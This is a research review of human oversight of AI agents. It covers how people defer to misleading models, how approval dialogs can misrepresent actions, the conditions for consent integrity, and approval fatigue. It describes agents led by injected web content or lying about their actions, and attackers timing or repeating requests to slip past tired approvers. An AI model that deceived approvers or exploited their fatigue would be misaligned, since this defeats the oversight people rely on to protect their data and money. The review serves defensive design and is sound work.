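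The students became warier of a model that kept misleading them only when they learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of them on the last question, and one that had been right four times persuaded 90%. The researchers had chosen questions the students were unsure about. In a later experiment, they chose questions the students had answered correctly and were very sure about. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong still talked 48% of them out of the correct answer.

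PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the rate at which participants rejected wrong answers from 20% to 42%. Outside the laboratory, the feedback would be harder to provide than the bonus, and it is rare when an attacker is involved. For example, a manager whose agent recommends the wrong candidate may never learn that a better one applied.

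In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, even the students who noticed that the model was often wrong couldn't tell why. They rated "it made mistakes" and "someone told it to mislead me" as about equally likely explanations. This resembles the gap in HAT-Lab between sensing a problem and identifying the attack. People who suspect only a mistake will probably correct it and keep using the assistant, even though an attack would give them reason to stop and tell their employer.

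#### Studies in which people resisted bad advice

Two other studies found much less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts first estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI's estimate. They switched from a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That figure understates how often they followed bad advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

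*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. The two groups followed wrong AI advice at rates of 3.9% and 9.0% respectively, and both rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A defence that only made people more suspicious could therefore do harm by leading them to ignore correct advice.

In both studies, people had formed their own opinion before the AI gave advice. In HAT-Lab the agent did the work and the participant looked at the result, often without an opinion to compare it with. That probably explains some of the difference, but not all of it, because the students in the study by Jones and colleagues had also answered first. They then talked with the model, which could counter their objections. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a one-line hint, the share of students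 who changed a correct answer fell from 42% to 17%. An assistant that can explain its advice may be harder to resist than one that only displays a number.

### Does being fooled teach people to be careful?

Li and colleagues suggest using HAT-Lab as a "security flight simulator", where people can experience attacks safely and learn from them. In the groups with reminders and alerts, over 90% of participants who had noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future.

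The 90% figure reflects what people said they intended to do at the end of a session, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone's behaviour changed. It also comes from people who had already caught an attack. Elsewhere the paper attributes the figure to "deceived users", which overstates the evidence for the training, because the people who most need it are those who noticed nothing.

General teaching about AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect people from an assistant's bad advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received good ones. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the doctors might have done even worse without the course.

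The programming experiment has better evidence that experience can help. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had really performed. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors before seeing these results and 18 of 35 afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because every participant saw their results.

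The improvement may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. But an office worker may see hundreds of correct answers between attacks.

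## What must an approval dialog guarantee?

Even a suspicious person can approve the wrong action if the approval dialog describes it wrongly. Participants in HAT-Lab could reread a CV or look up a citation, but someone whose agent asks to run a command or send a payment may have nothing to go on except the dialog.

Designers of digital signatures and online banking have worked on the same problem for more than twenty years. Some of their solutions carry over to agents.

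### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a code that a computer calculates from a document and the signer's secret key. Anyone can later check that the key signed exactly that document. But the signature is no evidence of what the signer saw on the screen. Security researchers therefore also ask for "what you see is what you sign", which means that the text a person reads must match the content the signature covers.

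Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, call the phrase "what you see is what you sign" "intrinsically wrong", because nobody reads the bits of a document. A program turns the bits into letters and pictures, and another program might display the same bits differently. Even with an ordinary contract, the signer can't check this translation by eye. They propose that the document should mean the same to the signer and to anyone who checks the signature later.

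In online banking, malware on a customer's computer can show a payment to the landlord while it sends the bank a different account number. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen) describes how banks deal with this. The bank sends the payment details it received, along with a one-time code, to a small device it has given the customer. If the details match what the customer meant to pay, the customer types the code into the computer. The malware can't change the device's screen or get the code from it. The device gives the customer a trusted path, a channel between a person and a trusted component that other software can't imitate, cover or answer.

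The customer still has to compare the two sets of details. In *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008) concluded that confirming each payment over a separate channel stopped some attacks but not other, fairly obvious ones. Kiljan and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people are unreliable at comparing numbers. They suggest that the customer should instead type the payee and amount into the trusted device, which then produces a code that contains both, so the customer has nothing to compare. They call this "what you enter is what you sign".

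European law has required a version of these protections for years. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), a bank that has to authenticate an online payment must tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must make it invalid. The bank may accept each code only once. It must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. If the payer uses a phone for both banking and authentication, the bank must keep the sensitive software in a separate secure environment. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the regulation doesn't prescribe a technology, so banks can use a card reader, an app or something else.

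### Hardware wallets and the Bybit theft

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the keys to someone's cryptocurrency. Ledger, which makes them, describes a design in which a secure chip controls the screen directly, so malware on a connected computer cannot change what the screen shows.

That protection does little if the person approving can't understand the screen. When a wallet can't decode a transaction, its owner sees only raw data and has to approve it without being able to check it, which the industry calls blind signing. In February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that the transaction needed approval from at least three people, and that the attackers altered what the signers saw in the wallet software. Requiring several signers added little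 protection because the same altered software misled all of them.

The signers also had hardware wallets, which could have exposed the fraud. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) partly blames the devices, which didn't display the full meaning of a transaction. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the signers approved without checking the full details on the device. Both accounts may be right, since few people would study a screen of raw data closely. A better display can make the details clearer, but it can't ensure that signers check them.

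The industry's answer is "clear signing". The developers of a blockchain application publish a file that translates each of its functions into plain language, and the wallet uses the file to show who will receive what (Ledger, *Clear Signing overview*). *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) announced in May that the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, would look after the shared collection of these files. Ledger's devices go back to blind signing if an application has no file.

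### Four conditions for consent integrity

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. It calls the property that approval dialogs lack "consent integrity", meaning that the action that runs is the one the person was truthfully shown and approved.

Weng's design places a mediator between the agent and the computer. This is a trusted program that the agent can't control. When the agent wants to do something consequential, the mediator intercepts the request, works out what it would do, asks the person and runs it only if they agree. Consent integrity then has four conditions:

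| Condition | What it requires | Mismatch that it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful rendering | The mediator writes the description from the action itself, not from the agent's account of it | The agent describes one action and requests another |
| Faithfulness | The description includes every fact that matters for security, even if the action is disguised | The description is accurate but leaves out the dangerous part |
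| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the dialog, cover it or answer it | The person sees an altered dialog, or the agent approves its own request |
| Binding | The approval is valid only for the exact action shown | The person approves one action and a different one runs |

An approval dialog must show the facts that matter for security, including where data will go on the internet, whether the action runs downloaded code, and whether it reads passwords. It must also warn the user if the action permanently deletes anything, gains extra privileges, or makes changes outside the folder where the agent is supposed to work.

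Suppose Priya asks her agent to pay 20 units to a stationery supplier that her company has used for years. The agent prepares the payment and adds a note, "Paying the stationery invoice". With truthful rendering, the mediator reads the payment order itself rather than relying on the note, and shows Priya the amount and the account that would receive the money.

The order might also contain an instruction to repeat the payment every month. "20 units to the stationery supplier" would then be true but incomplete, and a faithful dialog must also show that the payment repeats.

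To meet the third condition, the dialog appears somewhere the agent can't reach, such as Priya's phone, and only her tap can answer it. To meet the fourth, the mediator calculates a hash of the order, a short code that changes if any part of the order changes. It calculates the hash again just before sending the payment. If the amount is now 200 or the account is different, the hashes don't match and the mediator blocks the payment.

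Priya needs all four guarantees. If only binding were missing, for example, she would see an accurate description of a payment that the bank might never receive.

### Why agents are harder than wallets

Weng gives two reasons why the banks' solution doesn't transfer directly. The first is that the agent normally writes the description, and the agent is the part under suspicion. A bank customer's computer may also be under suspicion, but the bank knows what payment order it received and can send the details to a separate device. An agent's developer has to add a mediator outside the agent to do the same job. Even when the agent is honest, this has a drawback, because the mediator can identify what a command does but may not have the agent's reason for running it.

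The second reason is that an agent's actions are hard to translate into terms a user can understand. Weng considers a wallet's transactions readable after a little decoding, which seems too optimistic because people have often had to approve transactions they couldn't read. The problem is worse for agents. A mediator detects low-level events, such as a program starting, a file changing or a connection opening. One command can start a second program that follows instructions in a third file, and an attacker can encode any of these to hide their purpose. The developers of a blockchain application can describe its functions in advance, but nobody can do that for every combination of commands.

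Payments are also unusually simple because the payee and the amount cover most of what a payer cares about. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested an agent's approval dialog that showed only those two facts. Their simulated user compared the dialog with the task and sometimes missed a difference. Attacks succeeded 20% of the time with this dialog and 6% of the time with a fuller one. The shorter dialog didn't show the text of an email or an extra recipient, so the simulated user couldn't object to either.

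### A weaker guarantee that software can meet

The second condition, faithfulness, can't be met in full because no analysis can reliably explain every action. Weng gives the standard example of compiled programs, whose workings are hard to read from outside. The paper therefore defines a weaker guarantee, under which the mediator must show every relevant fact it can reliably find. If it can't classify something, it must label it uninspectable or high-risk. The other three conditions stay the same.

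The weaker guarantee forbids a "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action goes ahead and the person has received neither the relevant fact nor the warning label. The mediator may fail to explain an action, but it may not present that action as safe. Approving an uninspectable action is rather like blind signing, because the person has to decide while knowing that they don't know what will happen.

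Weng's prototype command analyser decodes common encodings, reads the scripts that a command would run and tracks where files came from. If the agent downloads a file and later runs it, the dialog describes this as running code from the internet. Tools on a trust list may run without a prompt if the analysis finds no danger.

Weng tested it on two public collections compiled by others. One lists known ways to abuse ordinary programs and produced 1,330 commands. The other contains 28,798 examples of normal use.

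| What the prototype did | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, and named a specific danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asked, and called the action uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Let the command through silently | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The paper reports the 8.9% only indirectly, as the difference between all prompts (95.9%) and uninspectable commands.

The prototype caught 90.0% of the abuses, but mostly by reporting that it couldn't interpret them. It also prompted the user slightly more often on ordinary commands than on abuses, so a prompt alone was no reason to worry. A specific warning was more informative because it appeared more than three times as often on abuses as on ordinary commands.

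Part of this comes from the choice of commands. The abuses involve 478 programs, many of them common enough to be on the trust list, while the ordinary examples cover 6,503 tools, most of them not on the list. Of the ordinary commands, 83.4% were labeled uninspectable only because they used a tool that wasn't on the list. Neither collection shows what a developer does in a day, and someone who mostly uses a few trusted tools would see far fewer prompts.

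The 133 silent passes also vary in seriousness. Weng classes 85 as changes to temporary folders and 19 as changes to project files that would do harm only if a later step used them. Another 8 were basic operations such as creating a folder. In the remaining 21, the prototype missed what an ordinary program could do.

### The trade-off behind the trust list

All 133 silent passes went through tools on the trust list. Shortening the list would let fewer abuses through but cause even more prompts on ordinary work, and lengthening it would do the opposite. Weng argues that a mediator that only looks at commands from outside can adjust this tradeoff but can't avoid it.

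If 10 of every 10,000 commands were harmful (an invented rate) and the prototype behaved as it did in the tests, it would ask the user to approve about 9 of the harmful commands and about 9,580 of the ordinary ones. Only about one prompt in 1,065 would concern a harmful command, which would likely cause approval fatigue.

Banks have trust lists too. The EU regulation lets them skip strong authentication for payees on a list the customer has created, although adding a payee to the list requires it. This is fairly safe because a trusted payee can only receive money, whereas a trusted program can do many things, and an attacker needs only one that causes harm. Banks may also skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, within limits on how many the customer can make before the next check. If Priya's 20 units were euros, her bank might not have to use strong authentication for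 the payment.

Better analysis can reduce silent passes somewhat. They fell from 15.0% to 10.0% when Weng added a check for changes outside the working folder and widened the search for commands that read passwords. Weng compares this work to a treadmill because new ways to misuse programs will keep appearing.

The prototype is far from a complete defence. Weng implemented the analysis, the description and the binding, but only assumed the trusted path. Weng also assumed "total mediation", which means that the agent can take consequential actions only through the mediator. The prototype refused all three actions that changed after approval, but an agent with another route to the computer could avoid that check. Weng also didn't connect the prototype to a real agent.

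It also got a perfect score on 22 malicious examples that Weng wrote, letting none pass silently. Weng warns against relying on this result, because an earlier version also got a perfect score on its own examples while missing common abuses. The same caution applies to other designs whose inventors tested them on scenarios they wrote themselves.

### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, implemented the dialog instead of assuming it, in a system for agents that act in a web browser. Translation is easier in a browser because a form has a destination and usually separate fields for the recipient and the amount, so software can often read the important facts directly.

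The system works in five steps:

1. It marks all text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it.
2. When the agent is about to submit something, the browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself, and doesn't rely on the button's label for them.
3. It compares these facts with the user's original request. It flags a recipient or amount that the user never mentioned, and any submission at all if the user had only asked for information.
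4. It shows the facts on a card in the browser's own interface, where a web page can't draw. The default answer is "Deny".
5. When the form is sent, the browser checks that the main facts, such as the recipient and the amount, still match the ones the user approved.

If Priya had told a browser agent to pay the supplier 20 units, the approval card would show the recipient and the amount and let her approve the payment with one tap. The card would show the new recipient with a warning if the page had secretly replaced the original one.

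The third step goes beyond Weng's conditions by having the software compare the action with the words the user typed, much as Kiljan and colleagues proposed for payments. A truthful dialog alone leaves the person to compare the action with what they wanted, which bank customers did badly. The software's comparison is fairly crude. It mostly looks for the recipient and amount in the text of the request, so it can miss a problem or raise a false alarm when the user words something differently.

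#### What the tests showed

Irshad and colleagues wrote 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate tasks. They ran them on web pages on their own computer and judged each attack by what the page received. Across 293 trials with five language models, attacks succeeded 78% of the time when the browser didn't ask for approval. An ordinary dialog that described the action by the button's label only reduced this to 72%, while the card reduced it to zero.

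The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without any dialog, and the card never caused a legitimate action to be refused. When the researchers turned off the first step, attacks still failed every time, so the protection didn't depend on the model resisting the injected text. The same check could therefore work with other models.

But no people took part. A fixed rule stood in for the user, and with the card it refused every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore means the system recognized every attack the agents attempted. It doesn't show how many people would have refused.

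In the comparison with the ordinary dialog, the simulated users also followed different rules, though the paper treats them as identical except for the evidence they saw. With the ordinary dialog, the simulated user refused only if the description contained one of five alarming words, such as "delete" or "pay", that was missing from the original request. With the card, the simulated user obeyed the warning. The fall from 72% to 0% therefore combines the benefit of a truthful description with that of a warning the user always obeys. Testing a version of the card without warnings would have helped to separate the two.

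Only two of the models ran the full set of scenarios. Three runs of 24 scenarios under four conditions should give 288 trials for each model, but the paper reports 133 for one and 115 for the other. The researchers left out trials in which the agent did nothing, for example because a provider had limited their use of the model. This probably didn't hide any successful attacks with the card, since an attack can't succeed if the agent does nothing. Leaving them out may have made the 78% and 72% too high, though. The paper also reports 24 scenarios in its methods but ten in the discussion of its limits.

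There is even less evidence for binding. It comes from one scenario in which the page changed the recipient after approval, and the paper leaves a systematic test for later. The check also covers only the main facts, so it is less strict than Weng's requirement that the whole action stay the same.

Finally, the design assumes that attackers can't tamper with the browser's own interface. Unit 42 gave some reason for caution about this when it demonstrated a Chrome extension putting its own code into the real Gemini panel. The user would also see the card often, with an average of 0.94 confirmations per legitimate task.

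### Does a truthful description lead to better decisions?

Kodathala and colleagues applied the EU payment rule to agents and tried to measure what each protection adds. Their system shows the user a card that a separate server writes from the agent's request. The user approves it on a phone, and the phone signs a code tied to that exact request.

Attacks that changed an action after approval succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session, but always failed against the full system, which binds each approval to a particular action. This result is almost true by definition, but binding is still the most dependable of the four conditions because it works even if the person isn't paying attention.

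How much a truthful description helped depended on who was reading it. In a replay of 609 pairs of tasks and attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing, 54% of the attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description, compared with 3% when the trusted card was used. The simulated user compared the card with the task perfectly, so these figures show the most that such a card could achieve.

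A second simulated user believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible. The card showed that explanation in a box marked as untrusted, and the attacks succeeded 54% of the time, as if the card weren't there. Removing the box cut the rate to 5%. This result counts against Weng's design, which also shows the agent's explanation with a label. If people read the friendly explanation and skip the technical facts, leaving it out or hiding it until someone asks for it would be safer, but would also make an honest agent's explanation harder to find.

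The researchers also asked 15 language models to act as approvers, a role some companies already give them. The models refused 30% of harmful actions when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. In one case, an email had a second recipient whom the agent hadn't mentioned. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

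The models also refused 16% of harmless actions when shown the card, compared with none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test, because its messages contained placeholder text that looked wrong to the models. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The card's extra details still gave the models more to object to, and people might also object to an unfamiliar but harmless fact.

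Using a phone for approval made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted dialog on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments let the attacker tamper with that computer's display, which is when a separate device should help.

Shipped products have failed to meet these conditions. Kodathala and colleagues could measure binding in eight agent toolkits, and in four of them an action could change after approval.

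### The gap between a truthful display and an understood one

None of these three papers tested its dialogs on people. Weng excludes comprehension from the guarantee and compares the design to a hardware wallet, which is responsible for showing the transaction correctly but not for whether its owner understands it. That is a reasonable way to divide the problem, but a company that installs such a dialog also needs its users to understand what they are approving.

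*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may lie outside the action itself. For example, an agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later ask to share that folder with a contractor. Both dialogs could be accurate, and the second request could look as harmless as the first unless the person remembers that the folder contains the customer list.

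An action can also have a result the person didn't expect, even if it is exactly the action they approved. The Ethereum Foundation warned in October 2026 that a valid signature doesn't always guarantee the result the signer wanted. It is exploring ways for users to set conditions on a transaction's outcome, so that the transaction fails if those conditions aren't met. An agent's user could set similar conditions on a payment or a file change, but this would be much harder for a task such as "tidy up the project".

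A truthful dialog can meet all four conditions and still let a payment go to an attacker. With the vendor email that Barracuda found, for example, the false task in the summary could persuade an employee to tell an agent to pay the attacker's account, believing it to be the vendor's new one. The dialog would show the correct amount and account number on a screen that no attacker can reach, and the bank would receive exactly the payment that the employee approved. The Verifiable Action Card would probably give no warning either, because the employee named the account.

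The employee needed to know that the account doesn't belong to the vendor, but the payment order doesn't contain that fact. A note that the company has never paid this account could give the employee a reason to stop and phone the vendor. Kodathala and colleagues' system includes a check for first-time recipients.

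## Why do people approve requests without checking them?

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts, according to the company's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An approval dialog that describes an action truthfully and completely still protects nobody if people click without reading it. The post attributes this to approval fatigue, which is careless approval caused by too many requests. At the time, Claude Code asked by default before running a command or changing a file.

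Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the rate at 97%. Both posts promote a feature that replaces most of these prompts with an automatic check, so the company had a reason to present the prompts as ineffective. The check became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August.

### What an approval rate can show

Even a careful user would approve nearly everything, because coding agents mostly ask to do ordinary things, such as running a project's tests. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless and useful, someone who reads every word will approve 97 of them, but so will someone who refuses three at random, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are checking.

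Anthropic compares the 97% with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for the work. Users reject 39% of plans, so they're clearly willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they'd prefer to do the job another way, whereas a request to run a test leaves little to disagree about. The comparison suggests that users think harder about plans, but it doesn't show how many dangerous commands they approve. To measure that, a researcher needs to use requests for which the right answer is already known.

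### Tests with planted dangers

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports the results of a browser game in which players supervise a coding agent and approve or refuse its commands against the clock. The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. The average player missed about one threat in three, and 7% of players approved every request.

| Type of threat | What the command would do | Share that players missed |
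|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Delete files or remove protections on a large scale | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes | Alter settings in a way that keeps working later | 23.8% |
| Data theft or outside code | Send data to an unknown service or run an untrusted program | 33.4% |
| Reaching beyond the task | Read stored passwords or keys | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that look alarming, which a thief has little reason to use. They were three times as likely to miss commands that would expose passwords and keys.

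Three of the threats ran a script with an ordinary name. Players approved these 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the game's other attacks of that type. The game showed each script's contents just above the request, so many players either didn't read them or didn't understand them.

Carelessness can't explain all the mistakes, because players also refused many harmless commands. For example, 59% of the time they blocked a command that set up a company's internal source of software packages. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. A player who refuses a safe command has presumably looked at it and misjudged it, so reading more carefully wouldn't help much.

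The game's miss rate is a poor estimate of how often people miss threats at work. Players knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, whereas a real agent may go months without proposing one. Both should have made players more suspicious than usual. The time limit probably made them less suspicious, and their mistakes didn't lose any real data. The differences between types of threat are more informative because players faced all of them under the same conditions.

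Anthropic describes a test in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous request. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

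Fatigue can explain only part of this result, since more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. It may not fully explain the later decline either, because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who had seen 50 may have been less careful from the start. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own code at risk. Developers might be more careful with their own projects, though they would see dangerous requests far less often.

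Commands are hard to read, but people also approve unrequested actions that a dialog describes in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails and travel. They approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved those seven 40.3% of the time (96 of 238 decisions).

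Some of these approvals were probably sensible. The most popular extra action was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people allowed. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. A participant might also have wanted the travel insurance that the assistant offered to buy. It's harder to explain why 12 people let the assistant read private messages that it didn't need, or why 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Fatigue seems an unlikely reason, since the session had only 18 requests. The participants may have assumed that an assistant wouldn't ask without a good reason.

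### What developers report about their own habits

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a small difference that could easily be due to chance.

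The 61% includes anyone who often did this for at least one of seven types of action. For any single type, the share of all respondents was between 21% and 36%. Wu and colleagues point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action with a quick glance can be reasonable, but the 21% is for reading secrets and other sensitive files, where a mistake can be serious.

Wu and colleagues suggest why programmers check code more carefully than approval requests. Code stays in the project, where a programmer can see what changed and come back to it later. When an approval dialog appears, the programmer has to predict what a command will do, often in the middle of other work, and the effects may never show up in the code.

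Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Among those who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more. Some of the gap could still come from people who tend to tick many boxes in a survey. The survey also can't show whether developers learned about the incidents before or after forming their habits.

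In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share may be higher, since people don't always notice or admit such a change.

The researchers also interviewed 18 practitioners. One said that reading and answering each request "really is exhausting". Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. These people understood fairly well the trade-off they were making. Their agent saved them time, and they didn't want to use all of it on supervision.

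### How attention fades

People can also gradually stop noticing a message they see repeatedly, without deciding to ignore it. This is called habituation. Psychologists commonly explain it with the theory that the brain compares each new message with its memory of earlier ones and responds less when they match.

People can get used to security warnings very quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while they looked at these warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision fell sharply the second time people saw a warning, and kept falling with further viewings.

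*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) is a larger project that followed the process over days and weeks. The researchers first scanned 15 people on five consecutive days, tracking their eyes as they looked at 260 images of warnings and ordinary software each day. On average, a participant's eyes came to rest on 9.1 points of a warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

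Nobody normally sees that many warnings in half an hour, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field experiment. They asked students to install and rank apps on their own phones, and 102 completed enough of the experiment to count. The students saw about five permission warnings each weekday. The researchers had told them to reject any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as recording from the microphone at any time, and the students had passed a quiz on the rule. Students who always saw the same warning design rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. The decline was smaller for students whose warnings kept changing appearance.

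Five warnings a day is far fewer than a coding agent can produce, so habituation doesn't require an exhausting volume of requests. But the students may also have learned that the warnings were unimportant, since some installed risky apps and saw nothing bad happen. The field experiment can't separate this learning from fading attention. The brain scans help separate them, because the people in the scanner were only looking at pictures and had no consequences to learn from.

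Habituation makes changes easy to miss, which matters when one dangerous request follows many harmless ones. In an earlier experiment that Vance and colleagues summarise, people saw the same dialog many times in quick succession before its text changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. According to *The Fog of Warnings*, habituation to harmless notifications from other software can also spread to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

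People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown to real users. Users continued past a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about connections that might not be secure. For Chrome's, the rate was 70.2%, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013). The researchers thought Chrome's users were either ignoring valid warnings or seeing too many false ones.

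The lower rates probably don't apply to agents. A browser shows a malware warning only when it detects something suspicious. Most agents request approval for certain categories of action, such as running a command, whether or not anything looks wrong. A user who sees hundreds of these requests has good reason to treat them as routine.

### Why approving everything seems to work

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's agent makes 100 requests a day and one request in 5,000 is hostile. She would see a hostile request about once every 50 working days. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.98% of the time, so even perfect checking would rarely change her decision.

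A developer might get 100 approval requests a day, with one hostile request every 50 days on average. If she spent 15 seconds checking each request, it would take 25 minutes a day, or almost 21 hours for each hostile request. That may be worth the time if the hostile request would have given away the keys to her employer's servers. But she would spend the 25 minutes every day and rarely see a benefit. If hostile requests arrive at random, more than a third of developers in her position would see none in the first 50 days.

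We could learn almost nothing about her safety from her approval rate. At Anthropic's 97%, she would refuse 150 of those 5,000 requests. Security depends only on whether the hostile request was among those 150, and that would barely change the percentage.

Her own experience would also teach her to approve, because the consequences she can see nearly all favour it:

| | She approves | She refuses |
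|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | The work continues | The work stops or slows down, and she may realise that she was too cautious |
| Hostile request | The work often seems to continue normally | She prevents the theft, but may never learn that there was one |

An infostealer is designed to go unnoticed, so even a disastrous approval can seem correct. In the experiments on AI advice, people became warier of a misleading model when someone told them the right answer. Approval dialogs rarely provide such feedback.

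People also hand over more decisions completely as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, discussed in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Resilient Cyber sees this as a deliberate change from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

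That's a reasonable way to supervise an agent that might edit the wrong file, because the user can usually undo the edit. It protects much less against an attack, because stopping the agent doesn't bring back a password it has already sent. The figures may also exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who dislike giving an agent freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session.

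*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of things going wrong when AI agents worked with people's files, and found that problems with user review contributed in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had automatic approval. In 31, the approval dialog showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both. These figures don't show how risky automatic approval is, because the reports leave out sessions in which it caused no trouble.

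The same odds should worry the developer's employer more. If 1,000 people each received 100 requests a day, and one in 5,000 was hostile, the company would face 20 hostile requests a day, even though each employee could go for weeks without seeing a reason to check. If its staff refused only 13.6% of them, like the testers in Anthropic's study, about 17 would get through.

### How attackers can use timing and volume

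None of these studies included an attacker who chose when to make a request, so the evidence on timing is indirect. But both the game and Anthropic's test suggest that a dangerous request is less likely to be caught late in a session. The game's players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, though Wauters notes that they may have been rushing before time ran out. In HAT-Lab, some participants said they had checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest.

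An agent's ordinary work produces harmless requests, and approving each one makes the next easier to approve. An attacker can benefit from this without having to produce those requests. If a hostile instruction takes effect near the end of a long task, the person may therefore be paying less attention than at the beginning.

Attackers can also benefit when an agent asks again after a refusal. In some of Trend Micro's tests of the malicious OpenClaw skill, the agent kept prompting the user to install a "driver". If each decision were independent, someone who refuses a suspicious request 90% of the time would have a 65% chance of approving it at least once in ten attempts. Real decisions aren't independent, though. Repetition could make a person more suspicious, or it could persuade them that the task can't continue until they agree.

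Attackers can also exploit the way people divide their attention. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to change or delete things or to gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save effort, but 98.1% were more willing to let an agent read something than to grant it other permissions. To steal passwords, an attacker only needs the agent to read them and send them out.

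Most respondents also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They can only stick to that if they notice that a particular file is sensitive, and commands that read stored passwords or keys belonged to the type that players of the permission game missed most often. Sending the data out may not attract much attention either. Of the seven types of action in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often gave little scrutiny to using the internet, outside services or connected tools. An attack that first reads the data and then sends it through an ordinary-looking connection could avoid both of the things that usually make people check more closely.

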